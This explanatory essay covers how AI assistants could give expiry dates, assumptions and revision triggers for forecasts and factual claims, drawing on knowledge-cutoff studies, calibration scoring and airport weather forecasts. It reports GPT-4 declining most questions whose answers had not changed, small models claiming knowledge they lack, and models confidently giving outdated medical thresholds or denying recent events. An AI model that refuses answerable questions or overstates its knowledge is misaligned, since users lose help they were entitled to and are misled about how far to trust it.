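# How AI assistants can say when and why their forecasts and factual claims stop holding

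## What would it mean for an AI assistant to say when its answer stops holding?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from a large body of text that ends on some date. For months or years after that date, people ask them about prices, laws, office-holders or what is likely to happen next, and many act on the answers later still. An answer that was true or sensible when the text ended may no longer be by the time someone uses it.

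An assistant could state the limits of its answer by giving a date after which the reader should check again, the assumptions behind the forecast, and the events that should change it. These are the answer's validity conditions. The term covers both factual claims ("the rate is 6%") and forecasts ("the rate will fall"), although the two go out of date in different ways.

### One question, three answers

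Suppose that on December 5, 2026, an American house buyer asks an assistant whether to lock in a 30-year fixed mortgage rate now or wait for spring. The average rate is 7.21%, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). It was 6.19% a year earlier and had dipped to 5.98% before the US war with Iran began in late February and drove up oil prices and inflation. On a $400,000 loan, the rise from 5.98% to 7.21% adds roughly $325 to the monthly payment.

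A bare answer might be "Lock now. Rates will probably still be above 7% in spring." The same answer with a hedge might be "You may want to lock now, but rates are hard to predict and I'm not sure."

With validity conditions, the assistant would commit itself to more: "I would lock now. I think there is a 70% chance that the average rate will be above 7% at the end of March. I would check again after the Federal Reserve's decision on December 9. I am assuming that expensive oil will keep inflation high. If a monthly report before then shows annual inflation below 3%, I would lower the 70% to 45%." The December date is real, but the probabilities are illustrative.

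A hedge is wording that signals doubt without saying what the doubt depends on. Professional forecasters use it too. Fannie Mae's *Mortgage Rates Expected to Move Below 6 Percent by End of 2026* (2025), a press release from one of the two big government-backed buyers of US mortgages, put the rate at 5.9% for the end of 2026. Its small print warns that the views of the research group behind the forecast, which are not necessarily those of the company, rest on "a number of assumptions" and may change without notice, but names none of the assumptions. Fannie Mae's *Economic Developments* (2025), published the next month, repeated the 5.9% and added that the interest-rate forecasts used rates from September 30. That is an as-of date. It tells a reader where the information stops, and nothing about how long the forecast stays good. (What readers do with hedges is a separate question, for experiments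 to answer.)

### What each condition is for

An expiry date is the date after which a reader should check a claim again before relying on it. Sometimes a calendar is enough to set one. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)* lists December 8–9 for the central bank's next decision on short-term interest rates, and ABA Banking Journal (2024) published the same dates more than two years ahead. A model without data on current mortgage rates could still have given December 9 as the expiry date for a claim about them. The reader can expect news that day that bears on the claim, though the claim may still hold afterward, since the Federal Reserve may leave rates alone.

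An assumption is something the forecaster takes to be true and on which the forecast depends. A reader who knows the assumption can see why the forecast could fail. In October 2025, Fannie Mae published its 5.9% mortgage rate forecast beside an inflation forecast of 2.7% for 2026. It did not say that one depended on the other, but this is a fair inference because inflation is among the main influences on mortgage rates. After the war began, *Fannie Mae just dramatically upped its 2027 mortgage rate expectations* (Liezel Once, 2026) reported annual inflation of 3.7% in September and the Federal Reserve's first rate rise in more than three years. Fannie Mae now expected a mortgage rate of 7.4% for the last quarter of 2026. A borrower who had known that the 5.9% forecast depended on inflation below 3% would have had a reason to drop it well before Fannie Mae did.

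A revision trigger is an observable event that should change the forecast by a stated amount or in a stated direction. One occurred the day before our buyer's question, when the November jobs report showed a loss of 6,000 jobs where forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data* reported that its own rate index fell 0.07 percentage points that day, and that inflation reports had often moved rates more than jobs reports in recent months. A trigger needs to state a size as well as a direction, because a buyer who knew only that weak jobs data lower mortgage rates might have waited for a far larger drop than the one that came.

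Triggers and assumptions overlap, since a trigger is often the first visible sign that an assumption has failed. But some assumptions have no such sign. Mike Fratantoni, chief economist of the Mortgage Bankers Association, told its annual conference that unsustainable deficits and debt were leading bond investors to push up long-term rates. That helps explain a forecast of high rates, but nobody can look up whether investors still feel that way. To turn it into a trigger, the forecaster would have to pick a number as a proxy, such as the yield on ten-year government bonds.

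The instruction to cut 70% to 45% is also a conditional forecast, a probability for one event given that some other event does or does not happen. It has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of an inflation report below 3% by the end of March at 20%. The overall 70% has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

0.70 = 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × *x*

which makes *x* about 0.76. If the winter passes without such a report, the forecast should creep up from 70% to 76%, even though nothing on the reader's watch list has happened.

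### Where the knowledge cutoff comes from

A developer first trains a model on a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant before releasing it. Anthropic (2026) describes this order for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Most of what a model can recall about the world comes from pretraining, so its knowledge ends at roughly the date when the collected text ends. Developers report this date as the knowledge cutoff.

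Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Opus 5.5, so the model's knowledge was already two or three months out of date when customers first used it. Developers define cutoffs differently. Anthropic has distinguished the date its training data ends from the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these dates were July 2025 and January 2025. The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a given subject, is often earlier than the reported one.

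After a model's release, the gap between its training data and the present grows by a day every day, because answering questions does not update the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, so that model's information is 219 days old on the day of the mortgage question, unless it looks something up. Older models also remain available. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside Claude Fable 5, with data up to January 2026.

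More time can pass between the assistant's answer and the buyer's use of it. If the buyer saves the reply and reopens it on February 5, 62 days after the assistant wrote it, an answer that GPT-6 Astra gave from training alone would rest on information 281 days old.

Much can change in less time than that. In July 2026 Fannie Mae was still forecasting rates of 6.3% through 2027 (Martinez, 2026, *Budget for 6.3% rates through 2027, Fannie Mae warns*). By mid-October it was forecasting 7.5% for every quarter of 2027. A model whose training text ended between those dates would have learned the lower figure from a reputable source, with no sign that anything was wrong with it.

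### Three ways an answer goes bad

Sometimes an answer stops holding because the fact changes, and an expiry date suits these cases. "The average 30-year rate is 5.98%" was correct for a short while in early 2026. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) studies fact duration, the time a fact stays true before another answer replaces it. Its example is the host city of the last Summer Olympics, which holds for four years, whereas the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac publishes a new average mortgage rate every week. A drifted fact is one whose correct answer has changed since the model's cutoff.

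A forecast can also stop holding because an assumption fails, as happened to Fannie Mae's 5.9% forecast. Fannie Mae made no factual error in September 2025, but the conditions its forecast depended on changed. With a stated assumption or a trigger, readers could have recognized that the forecast no longer held.

Finally, the answer may have been wrong from the start. An assistant might tell the buyer that the Federal Reserve sets mortgage rates, when it actually sets a short-term rate that can influence mortgage rates through the bond investors who watch it. Adding a validity condition wouldn't correct this error. "Valid until December 9" would make the answer more misleading, since a reader would take the claim to be true until then.

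The share of errors caused by outdated answers depends on the model. Zhang and Choi tested T5, an older language model trained on answers from 2018. It scored 36.0% against the correct answers for 2018 and 17.4% against those for 2021, by which time 48% of the questions had new answers. Ageing therefore lowered its score by 18.6 points. But T5 had missed 64% of the questions by the 2018 answers, and even perfect expiry dates would not have fixed those errors. Current models know far more than T5 did, so presumably fewer of their answers are wrong from the start and ageing accounts for a larger share of their errors.

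### Calibration and scoring

A forecast can miss without having stopped holding. If the assistant gives a 70% chance and the rate ends March at 6.9%, that miss may be one of the three in ten the forecast allowed for. Checking whether the probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen takes many forecasts.

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. If it gives 80% to each of 100 claims, about 80 should prove true. If only 60 do, it is overconfident by 20 points. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share correct. By this measure, T5's error doubled from 0.13 on the 2018 answers to 0.26 on the 2021 answers. Zhang and Choi then set its confidence to zero wherever they knew the answer had changed. Accuracy stayed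 at 17.4% because the model's answers were the same, but the calibration error fell to 0.12. This is about the most that perfect knowledge of which answers had expired could do for a model working from memory. It would restore the model's earlier calibration but would not help it answer more questions correctly.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gives 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the others. The Brier score distinguishes them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Over the ten days, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21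 and the other averages 0.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting the probability it believes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition and uses the score to train language models. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely but considers reporting a different probability. The table compares the average score it should expect from each report under the Brier score and under a rule that takes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

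| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting their actual belief. With belief *p* and report *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Scoring by the absolute difference is not proper, because the forecaster can improve their expected score by feigning certainty.

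### A working precedent: airport forecasts

Pilots already rely on forecasts that come with an expiry time and rules for revision. US forecasters write a terminal aerodrome forecast for the area within five miles of an airport's runways. Under the National Weather Service directive *Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts* (2024), each forecast ordinarily covers 24 hours, or 30 at certain international airports, and its coded text includes the start and end of that period. A new forecast normally follows every six hours and cancels the old one.

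Between issues, forecasters amend the forecast if the weather crosses a published threshold, or they expect it to, and they judge that the change will last at least half an hour. The default thresholds include a cloud base of 1,000 feet and visibility of three miles, and airports can have their own. The directive also recommends an amendment when an unforecast thunderstorm arrives or a forecast one does not appear. For wind, it recommends an amendment when the mean speed differs from the forecast by 10 knots or more and at least one of the two speeds is 12 knots or more. Small fluctuations do not count, and the directive warns against "chasing the observation". An amended forecast still expires at the end of the original period.

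The service also uses different codes for corrections and amendments. A forecaster issues a correction after finding a typing error or a wrong time, and an amendment when the weather has departed from the forecast. Airlines can therefore tell whether a forecast was wrong when it was issued or stopped matching the weather later.

Airport forecasts are only a partial parallel for an AI assistant. They state no assumptions, and the thresholds are in the directive rather than the forecast. Conditional wording also has limits, and the service reminds forecasters that users base their decisions on the worst conditions mentioned anywhere in a forecast, however the forecaster qualifies them.

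The larger difference is that someone at the weather service keeps checking the forecast after it is issued. Where an airport's observations stop for part of the day, the forecast stays valid but includes the remark AMD NOT SKED, short for "amendment not scheduled", so pilots know not to expect an update during those hours. An assistant's answer usually gets no updates once the conversation ends. The buyer with the mortgage question has to watch for changes, and can do so only if the answer includes what to watch for.

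## Do models know where their own knowledge ends?

An assistant needs to know how old its information is to say when an answer from memory will stop being reliable. It could use the cutoff date its developer publishes or the date the model gives when asked. Researchers have tested both, and the published date is usually more accurate. But no single date describes what a model knows, because its knowledge ends at different times for different subjects.

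### Why one cutoff date misleads

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model's reported cutoff from its effective one. They imagine someone asking a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

"Dated Data" estimates models' effective cutoffs using 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, with a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. It measures each model's perplexity on every version, which is roughly how badly the model predicts the text word by word. Models predict text better if they have trained on it, so the version of Wikipedia a model knows best is the one from the month with the lowest average perplexity.

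Some of the models were trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that includes three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. Their lowest point fell in March 2020, as expected. RedPajama, a newer open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its lowest point fell in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because a crawl made in 2023 also picks up pages that other sites copied from Wikipedia years earlier. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers.

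This method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which companies often don't release, so researchers have to test commercial models by asking them questions instead. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public that month. They fitted a curve with a high plateau, a slope and a low plateau to each model's monthly scores, and took the first month on the low plateau as the boundary of the model's knowledge.

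By this measure, the latest reported cutoffs are fairly accurate. The boundary matched the developer's date for Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026). It came two months after OpenAI's date for GPT-6 Astra and four months after OpenAI's date for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the boundary marks the end of a decline in accuracy. Haiku 5.5 began to lose accuracy in October 2025, eight months before its reported cutoff. Its boundary also varied by subject. It fell in March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news, and August for economic data and policy, although August is at the edge of the months that Li and colleagues tested.

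Claude Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, has two official cutoff dates. Its training data ends in July 2025, according to Anthropic's help page, and its reliable knowledge ends in February 2025. Li and colleagues also put the boundary in February, when the model's accuracy fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. Someone who had read only the help page would place the end of its reliable knowledge five months too late. The measurement is uncertain, though. When they repeated it on resampled questions, most estimates fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

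### Several cutoffs in one model

Results for general news differ from those for finance. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) contains 1,713 questions, about seven a week, on events between 2021 and 2025 that nobody could have predicted. A typical question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

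The researchers then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden drops. It divides the series into segments whose scores lie close to the segment's average. Each extra cut carries a penalty, so the algorithm adds one only where the average shifts enough to justify it. It doesn't need the number of drops in advance, so it can find several in one model. The researchers also counted refusals, because a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events will score zero on them even if its training data covered those events.

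The table compares the drops they found with the cutoffs that developers published and those the models gave when asked.

| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
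| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on the next 22 months and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it first on text up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later material. But in their results, eleven models from nine developers, including Sonnet 4, have their first drop on either February 19 or February 26, 2023, and it would be odd for nine companies to have stopped collecting text within a week of each other. More likely, the questions became harder at that point, or the web data that all these companies use became thinner. The later drops vary much more across models and are better evidence of where each model's training ended.

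Models tend to give too early a date for their own cutoff. Of the 23 models in the comparison with a published cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer's, six gave the same month and none gave a later one. One likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered when the developer collects the text. Models may also repeat cutoffs given for other models in their training text. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT.

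A model that gives an early cutoff may not behave cautiously. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions about events after its measured drop and got most of the rest wrong, while Sonnet 4 declined 95%.

### Claiming to know

A model that cannot tell when its knowledge ends might still recognise whether it knows a particular fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. They put each fact to each model in four separate prompts, for a total of 8,904 prompts per model.

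The first prompt is a multiple-choice question about the value, with four options for a number and three for a rate decision. The second, the "recall" prompt, lists each option twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. In the third, the model must "predict" the value and again choose whether to say it knows it. The fourth adds an instruction to answer as if it were the last day of the previous month.

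Many economic figures barely move from one month to the next, so a model could often be right by repeating the last value it remembers. Qian and colleagues therefore removed the numbers a model would get right this way and scored accuracy on only the remaining 1,340 facts. Guessing would score about 27% on these. They counted how often models claimed to know the answer over all 2,226 facts, so the first two columns below cover slightly different sets of questions.

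| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when claiming not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim to know less than they do. Llama claims to know slightly more than it does, and the two small Qwen models claim to know far more than they do, saying they know about 70% of the facts with accuracy not far above guessing. GPT-5's claims are still informative, since it was nearly always right when it claimed to know a value. But it was also right 61% of the time when it claimed not to know. For instance, it said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51.

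Newer models still claim to know less than they do. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their questions for January to September 2026, a period that runs past its cutoff. When it had to choose an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When it could also choose "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of the few answers it gave were right.

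Some of this caution may be reasonable. Picking the right price from four is easier than producing it unaided, and a model with a vague memory of a figure can correctly answer that it doesn't know it and still guess well. Over-claiming is worse in an assistant that dates its answers, because the reader gets no warning. Qian and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy fell for financial facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming to know facts dated up to early 2023. Pęzik and colleagues, who asked about news, put the last drop for the same model in September 2023. Its developer, Meta, gives December 2023 as the cutoff. A reader who asked Llama about inflation and trusted Meta's date would assume the model's knowledge was over two years more current than it was.

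Small changes in a prompt's wording also change how often models claim to know the answer. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to predict a value instead of recalling it, its claims of knowledge rose from 20% to 33%. The instruction to answer as of a past date had a much larger effect on GPT-5 and Llama. GPT-5's claims fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed (76% to 75%), and Llama's fell from 63% to zero with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%. These claims cannot be a direct readout of what the model has stored, because a sentence about the date can remove nearly all of them and leave the knowledge in place.

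### Two ideas of what year it is

To work out how old its information is, a model also needs today's date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that models have two separate notions of the present, which come from different stages of training.

A model's associative current year is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely than the present or future. To find it, the researchers gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the likelihood of the next word being in the past tense ("was", "were") or in the present or future ("is", "are", "will"). Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the result differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.7 years, though it identifies the version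 of Wikipedia a model predicts best, which can be much older than the rest of its data.

The second notion is the year a model gives when asked what year it is, its declarative current year. After pretraining alone, the small open model OLMo2-1B gave very different years depending on how the researchers phrased the question. Once it had also trained on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations and trained it again, it answered 2223, but it still used verb tenses as if the year were 2022.

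An instruction also affects the year a model states more than the verb tenses it uses. The researchers took a version of the model that had learned to use a stated year and told it that the current year was one between 1900 and 2250. It repeated the right year in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Some larger models did better. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and used matching tenses 53.3% of the time, the best result of any model tested. Qwen3.5-9B also stated every year correctly, but its tenses matched only 1.1% of the time.

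This seems to be because the two notions work through different parts of the model. The researchers could flip the verb's tense by swapping a small part of the model's internal activity, at the position of the year, between prompts with different years. This resembles the way models look up facts about a named person or place. The researchers found no comparable location for the stated year that held across differently worded questions. Editing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could shift either notion without shifting the other.

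These experiments show that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is poor evidence that a model has adjusted to the date. They measured verb tense and did not test whether an outdated associative year leads to outdated facts.

### Repeating old facts and denying new ones

Users see this problem in two forms, and the more common is a model stating an outdated fact as if it were current. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) asked 24 models about 130 facts that change, such as who leads a country or which club an athlete plays for, and checked the answers against the public database Wikidata in December 2023. GPT-4, the best of them, gave outdated answers for 13% of the facts, and ChatGPT for 35%. These figures understate how often the models give outdated answers, because a model got credit if it was right on any one of three wordings of the question.

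Outdated medical advice can do harm. In a test described in *LLMLagBench*, Llama 3.1 70B advised on factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. It relied on older, higher US thresholds and expressed no doubt, although the European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 4,290 scenarios based on changing clinical guidelines and found that they struggled to reject outdated recommendations.

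*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested whether newer training data helps models answer 363 multiple-choice questions about differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guidelines. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs fall before June 2023, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which all scored over 90%. The study attributes the gap to newer data rather than model size. That is plausible, since the questions cover only advice that changed, but the newer models are also more capable, and five models are too few to separate the two causes. Even so, Llama 3.3 70B's high score on guidelines from mid-2023 contrasts sharply with its financial results, which showed little knowledge of share prices or inflation after mid-2021.

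The other failure is to deny something that has happened. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replies that he is still alive as of 2025. He died in March of that year.

Anthropic had to correct a more prominent case through the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The prompt stated that "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States" and gave the date of his inauguration, January 20, 2025. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) explains that the model would otherwise deny that he was president. It had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and its training data ended too soon to outweigh this. Anthropic dropped the sentence with Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026.

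Anthropic says, though, that Opus 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. If Willison is right about the cause, the training data must have included the event, but the larger body of older text had more influence on the model's answer. A rule that flagged only claims about events after the reported cutoff would have missed this error.

### Where the date should come from

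A model's statement of its own cutoff is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how old its information is. The stated date tends to be too early, and can be off by nearly three years, as with GPT-OSS-120B. An assistant that relied on that model's stated cutoff of September 2021 would mark many sound answers as expired, and its users would soon learn to ignore the dates.

Developers can tell a model the current date and its knowledge cutoff. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, Claude's website and apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. That prompt doesn't apply to other companies' products that use Claude through its API, so their developers have to add the date themselves. A developer could also state the knowledge cutoff there and list any subjects for which the effective cutoff is earlier.

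If a developer doesn't publish a model's cutoff, someone else can measure it. *Re-Search* (2026), a study that needed cutoffs for six models, used an outside audit's estimate of December 2024 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because the developer had not reported one. Measuring a cutoff also takes little compute, since the test by Qian and colleagues needs only a single letter in reply to each prompt.

Anyone who measures a cutoff has to choose a point on the slope. Li and colleagues designed their boundary for people who test trading strategies on past data, who need the end of the slope to be sure that the model has not already seen the outcomes. Someone relying on an answer needs the start, because from then on the model has missed a growing share of events. For Claude Haiku 5.5, that means counting the age of its financial knowledge from October 2025 instead of June 2026. The assistant would still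 have to judge which facts have probably changed since then.

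## How can a model tell which facts have probably changed?

An assistant that dates its claims also needs to estimate how quickly each kind of fact changes, because the age of its information isn't enough to tell which facts have probably changed. If a model's training text ended in April 2026, its answer about the chemical symbol for gold is as reliable in December as it was in April, but its answer about who coaches a football club may be out of date.

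### Predicting how long a fact lasts

Researchers were estimating how long statements stay valid well before people used language models as assistants. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) traces this work back to a 2012 classifier for how long tweets stay informative and a 2019 one for sentences from news, blogs and Wikipedia. Zhang and Choi applied the idea to a model's own answers in a task they named fact duration prediction.

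Their rule compares two lengths of time. The gap, *m*, runs from the end of the model's training data to the moment of the question:

*m* = date of the question − date of the training data

(The paper prints this subtraction in the reverse order.) The duration, *d*, is how long the answer is predicted to stay true. If *m* is longer than *d*, the model should lower its confidence.

With a single number for *d*, the adjustment is abrupt, because confidence stays where it was until the gap passes *d* and then drops to zero. A second version of the system spreads its prediction over 13 possible durations, from seconds to centuries, and scales the confidence by the share that lies beyond the gap:

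adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(*d* > *m*)

If the system gives a 60% chance that an answer lasts longer than the gap, a confidence of 90% becomes 54%.

Zhang and Choi trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict how long facts stay true by filling in the blank at the end of sentences such as "Vanness Wu is the judge on Asia Got Talent, lasting ...". The training examples came from a public database of dated facts and from news stories that mention how long something lasted. The best version had not trained on real search questions, but its predictions for them were within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration.

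In the main test, described earlier, T5's accuracy on 322 search questions halved when it was scored against the 2021 answers instead of the 2018 ones. DPR, which looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, had a similar drop in accuracy, from 37.9% to 17.1%, and its calibration error nearly doubled. The table gives the calibration error on the 2021 answers after different adjustments to the systems' confidence.

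| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero for every answer that had in fact changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Zhang and Choi report an improvement of 50–60%, but the figures for their main system work out to 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. For T5, using predicted durations worked nearly as well as knowing exactly which answers had changed.

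However, much of this gain came from making the systems less confident about everything. Lowering confidence by the same amount for every answer achieved almost two-thirds of T5's improvement and nearly nine-tenths of DPR's. Predicted durations also did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer from T5 had a 77% chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, both before and after the adjustment. For DPR, the chance rose from 63% to 65%. An assistant that must decide which claims need a warning would therefore gain less from this method than one would expect from the calibration figures.

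One reason may be that the rule ignores when a fact began. When asked when a volcano last erupted in Iceland, the system had a 2018 answer from the dataset, which was 2010. It reasonably predicted that the answer would last ten years, and it did not adjust its confidence because only three years had passed since training. But ten years from 2010 is 2020, and the answer did change in March 2021. The better test is whether the start date plus the predicted duration falls before the date of the question. Zhang and Choi also describe this test but left it out of their system for simplicity.

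They also looked at GPT-4 without any such help, in May 2023. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. They counted any reply that mentioned the knowledge cutoff or real-time information as declining, so some of these replies may have contained an answer. Because these warnings appeared on most questions of both kinds, they gave readers very little help in deciding which answers to check.

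### From a half-life to an expiry date

A model can also use a predicted lifetime to give the reader a date. The simplest way is to borrow the idea of a half-life from radioactive decay and estimate how long it takes for half the facts of a given kind to change.

Suppose a model is 95% confident, as of its cutoff, that a certain person coaches a football club, and that half of all such facts change within two years. These figures are illustrative. The chance that the answer still holds *t* years after the cutoff is

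0.95 × 2^(−*t*/2)

The first number is the chance that the model had the right coach to begin with, and the second is the chance that the club has kept that coach since. (This leaves out the small chance that a wrong answer has become right.)

| Time since cutoff | Chance the answer holds |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 95% |
| 6 months | 80% |
| 12 months | 67% |
| 18 months | 56% |
| 24 months | 48% |

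To turn this into an expiry date, the assistant needs a minimum level of confidence. If the reader should not rely on anything below 80%, the answer expires when 0.95 × 2^(−*t*/2) = 0.80, so *t* is 2 × log₂(0.95/0.80), or about 0.5 years. If the model's knowledge of football ends on April 30, 2026, the answer expires in late October. If someone asks on December 5, the answer has already expired, and the assistant should tell them to check now.

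The time to expiry depends heavily on the minimum. The same answer would expire after two months with a minimum of 90%, and after 22 months with a minimum of 50%. The time to expiry is also proportional to the half-life, so if the half-life is off by a factor of two, the time to expiry is too.

Some software already uses this arithmetic. *HALO* (2025) estimates half-lives from past updates to a database and filters out facts whose validity has decayed below a threshold. *Springdrift* (2026) applies the half-life formula to the facts that an AI agent stores in memory, with a default half-life of 30 days.

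Assuming that every fact goes out of date at the same rate is risky. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) built an artificial database in which some facts typically lasted about 20 days and others about eight years, then tested how well different rules ranked current facts above outdated ones. Ignoring age scored 0.274, on a scale where higher is better. Using one half-life for every fact scored 0.015, because it ranked permanent facts low for being old. Using separate lifetimes for different kinds of fact, settings and individuals scored 0.260. That is no better than ignoring age, even on data made to suit the method, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a uniform half-life than for separate lifetimes.

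### Elections, contracts and other timetables

Using a half-life means assuming that a fact is equally likely to change every month, however long it has stood. That isn't true of many facts people ask about.

A half-life can mislead when a fact changes on a schedule, as the US presidency does. Five years might look like a reasonable half-life based on the historical average, and it implies a 13% chance of a new president in any year. That is probably too high for 2027, when only death, resignation or removal could bring a new president, and far too low for January 2029. Donald Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, and the constitution bars him from a third term. A model with an April 2026 cutoff that relied only on the half-life would still give a 68% chance that he was president on January 21.

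Contracts have the same effect on a smaller scale. A coach whose contract ends in June is much more likely to leave that month than in the month before. Claims about two coaches with the same typical tenure can need very different expiry dates if one coach has just signed and the other is in the final year. The start date would make no difference if the chance of leaving were constant, so leaving it out does the most harm for facts that change on a schedule.

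A model should treat scheduled and unscheduled change separately. For a fact about who holds a job, it can use a half-life to account for sackings and resignations, and the calendar to account for the end of the term or contract. The answer then expires on whichever date comes first. Zhang and Choi left regular, periodic change to future work.

For facts without a timetable, the rate may fall with age. Karhade fitted a formula in which the share of facts still current after time *t* is

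exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the typical lifetime and κ sets how the rate of change varies with age. When κ is 1, the rate is constant and the formula gives an ordinary half-life. When κ is below 1, facts that have lasted longer are less likely to change. For example, if κ is 0.5 and new facts have a half-life of two years, 86% of the facts that had already lasted ten years would last another two.

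Karhade grouped facts by how they behaved, using the edit histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and the records of 1,163 simulated patients. κ was between 0.17 and 0.70 in every Wikipedia group with any observed changes, and below 1 in nine of the ten patient-record groups. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, at 1.48, though that group had only 64 records. Doctors give these drugs on fixed schedules, so each dose is more likely than the one before to be the last.

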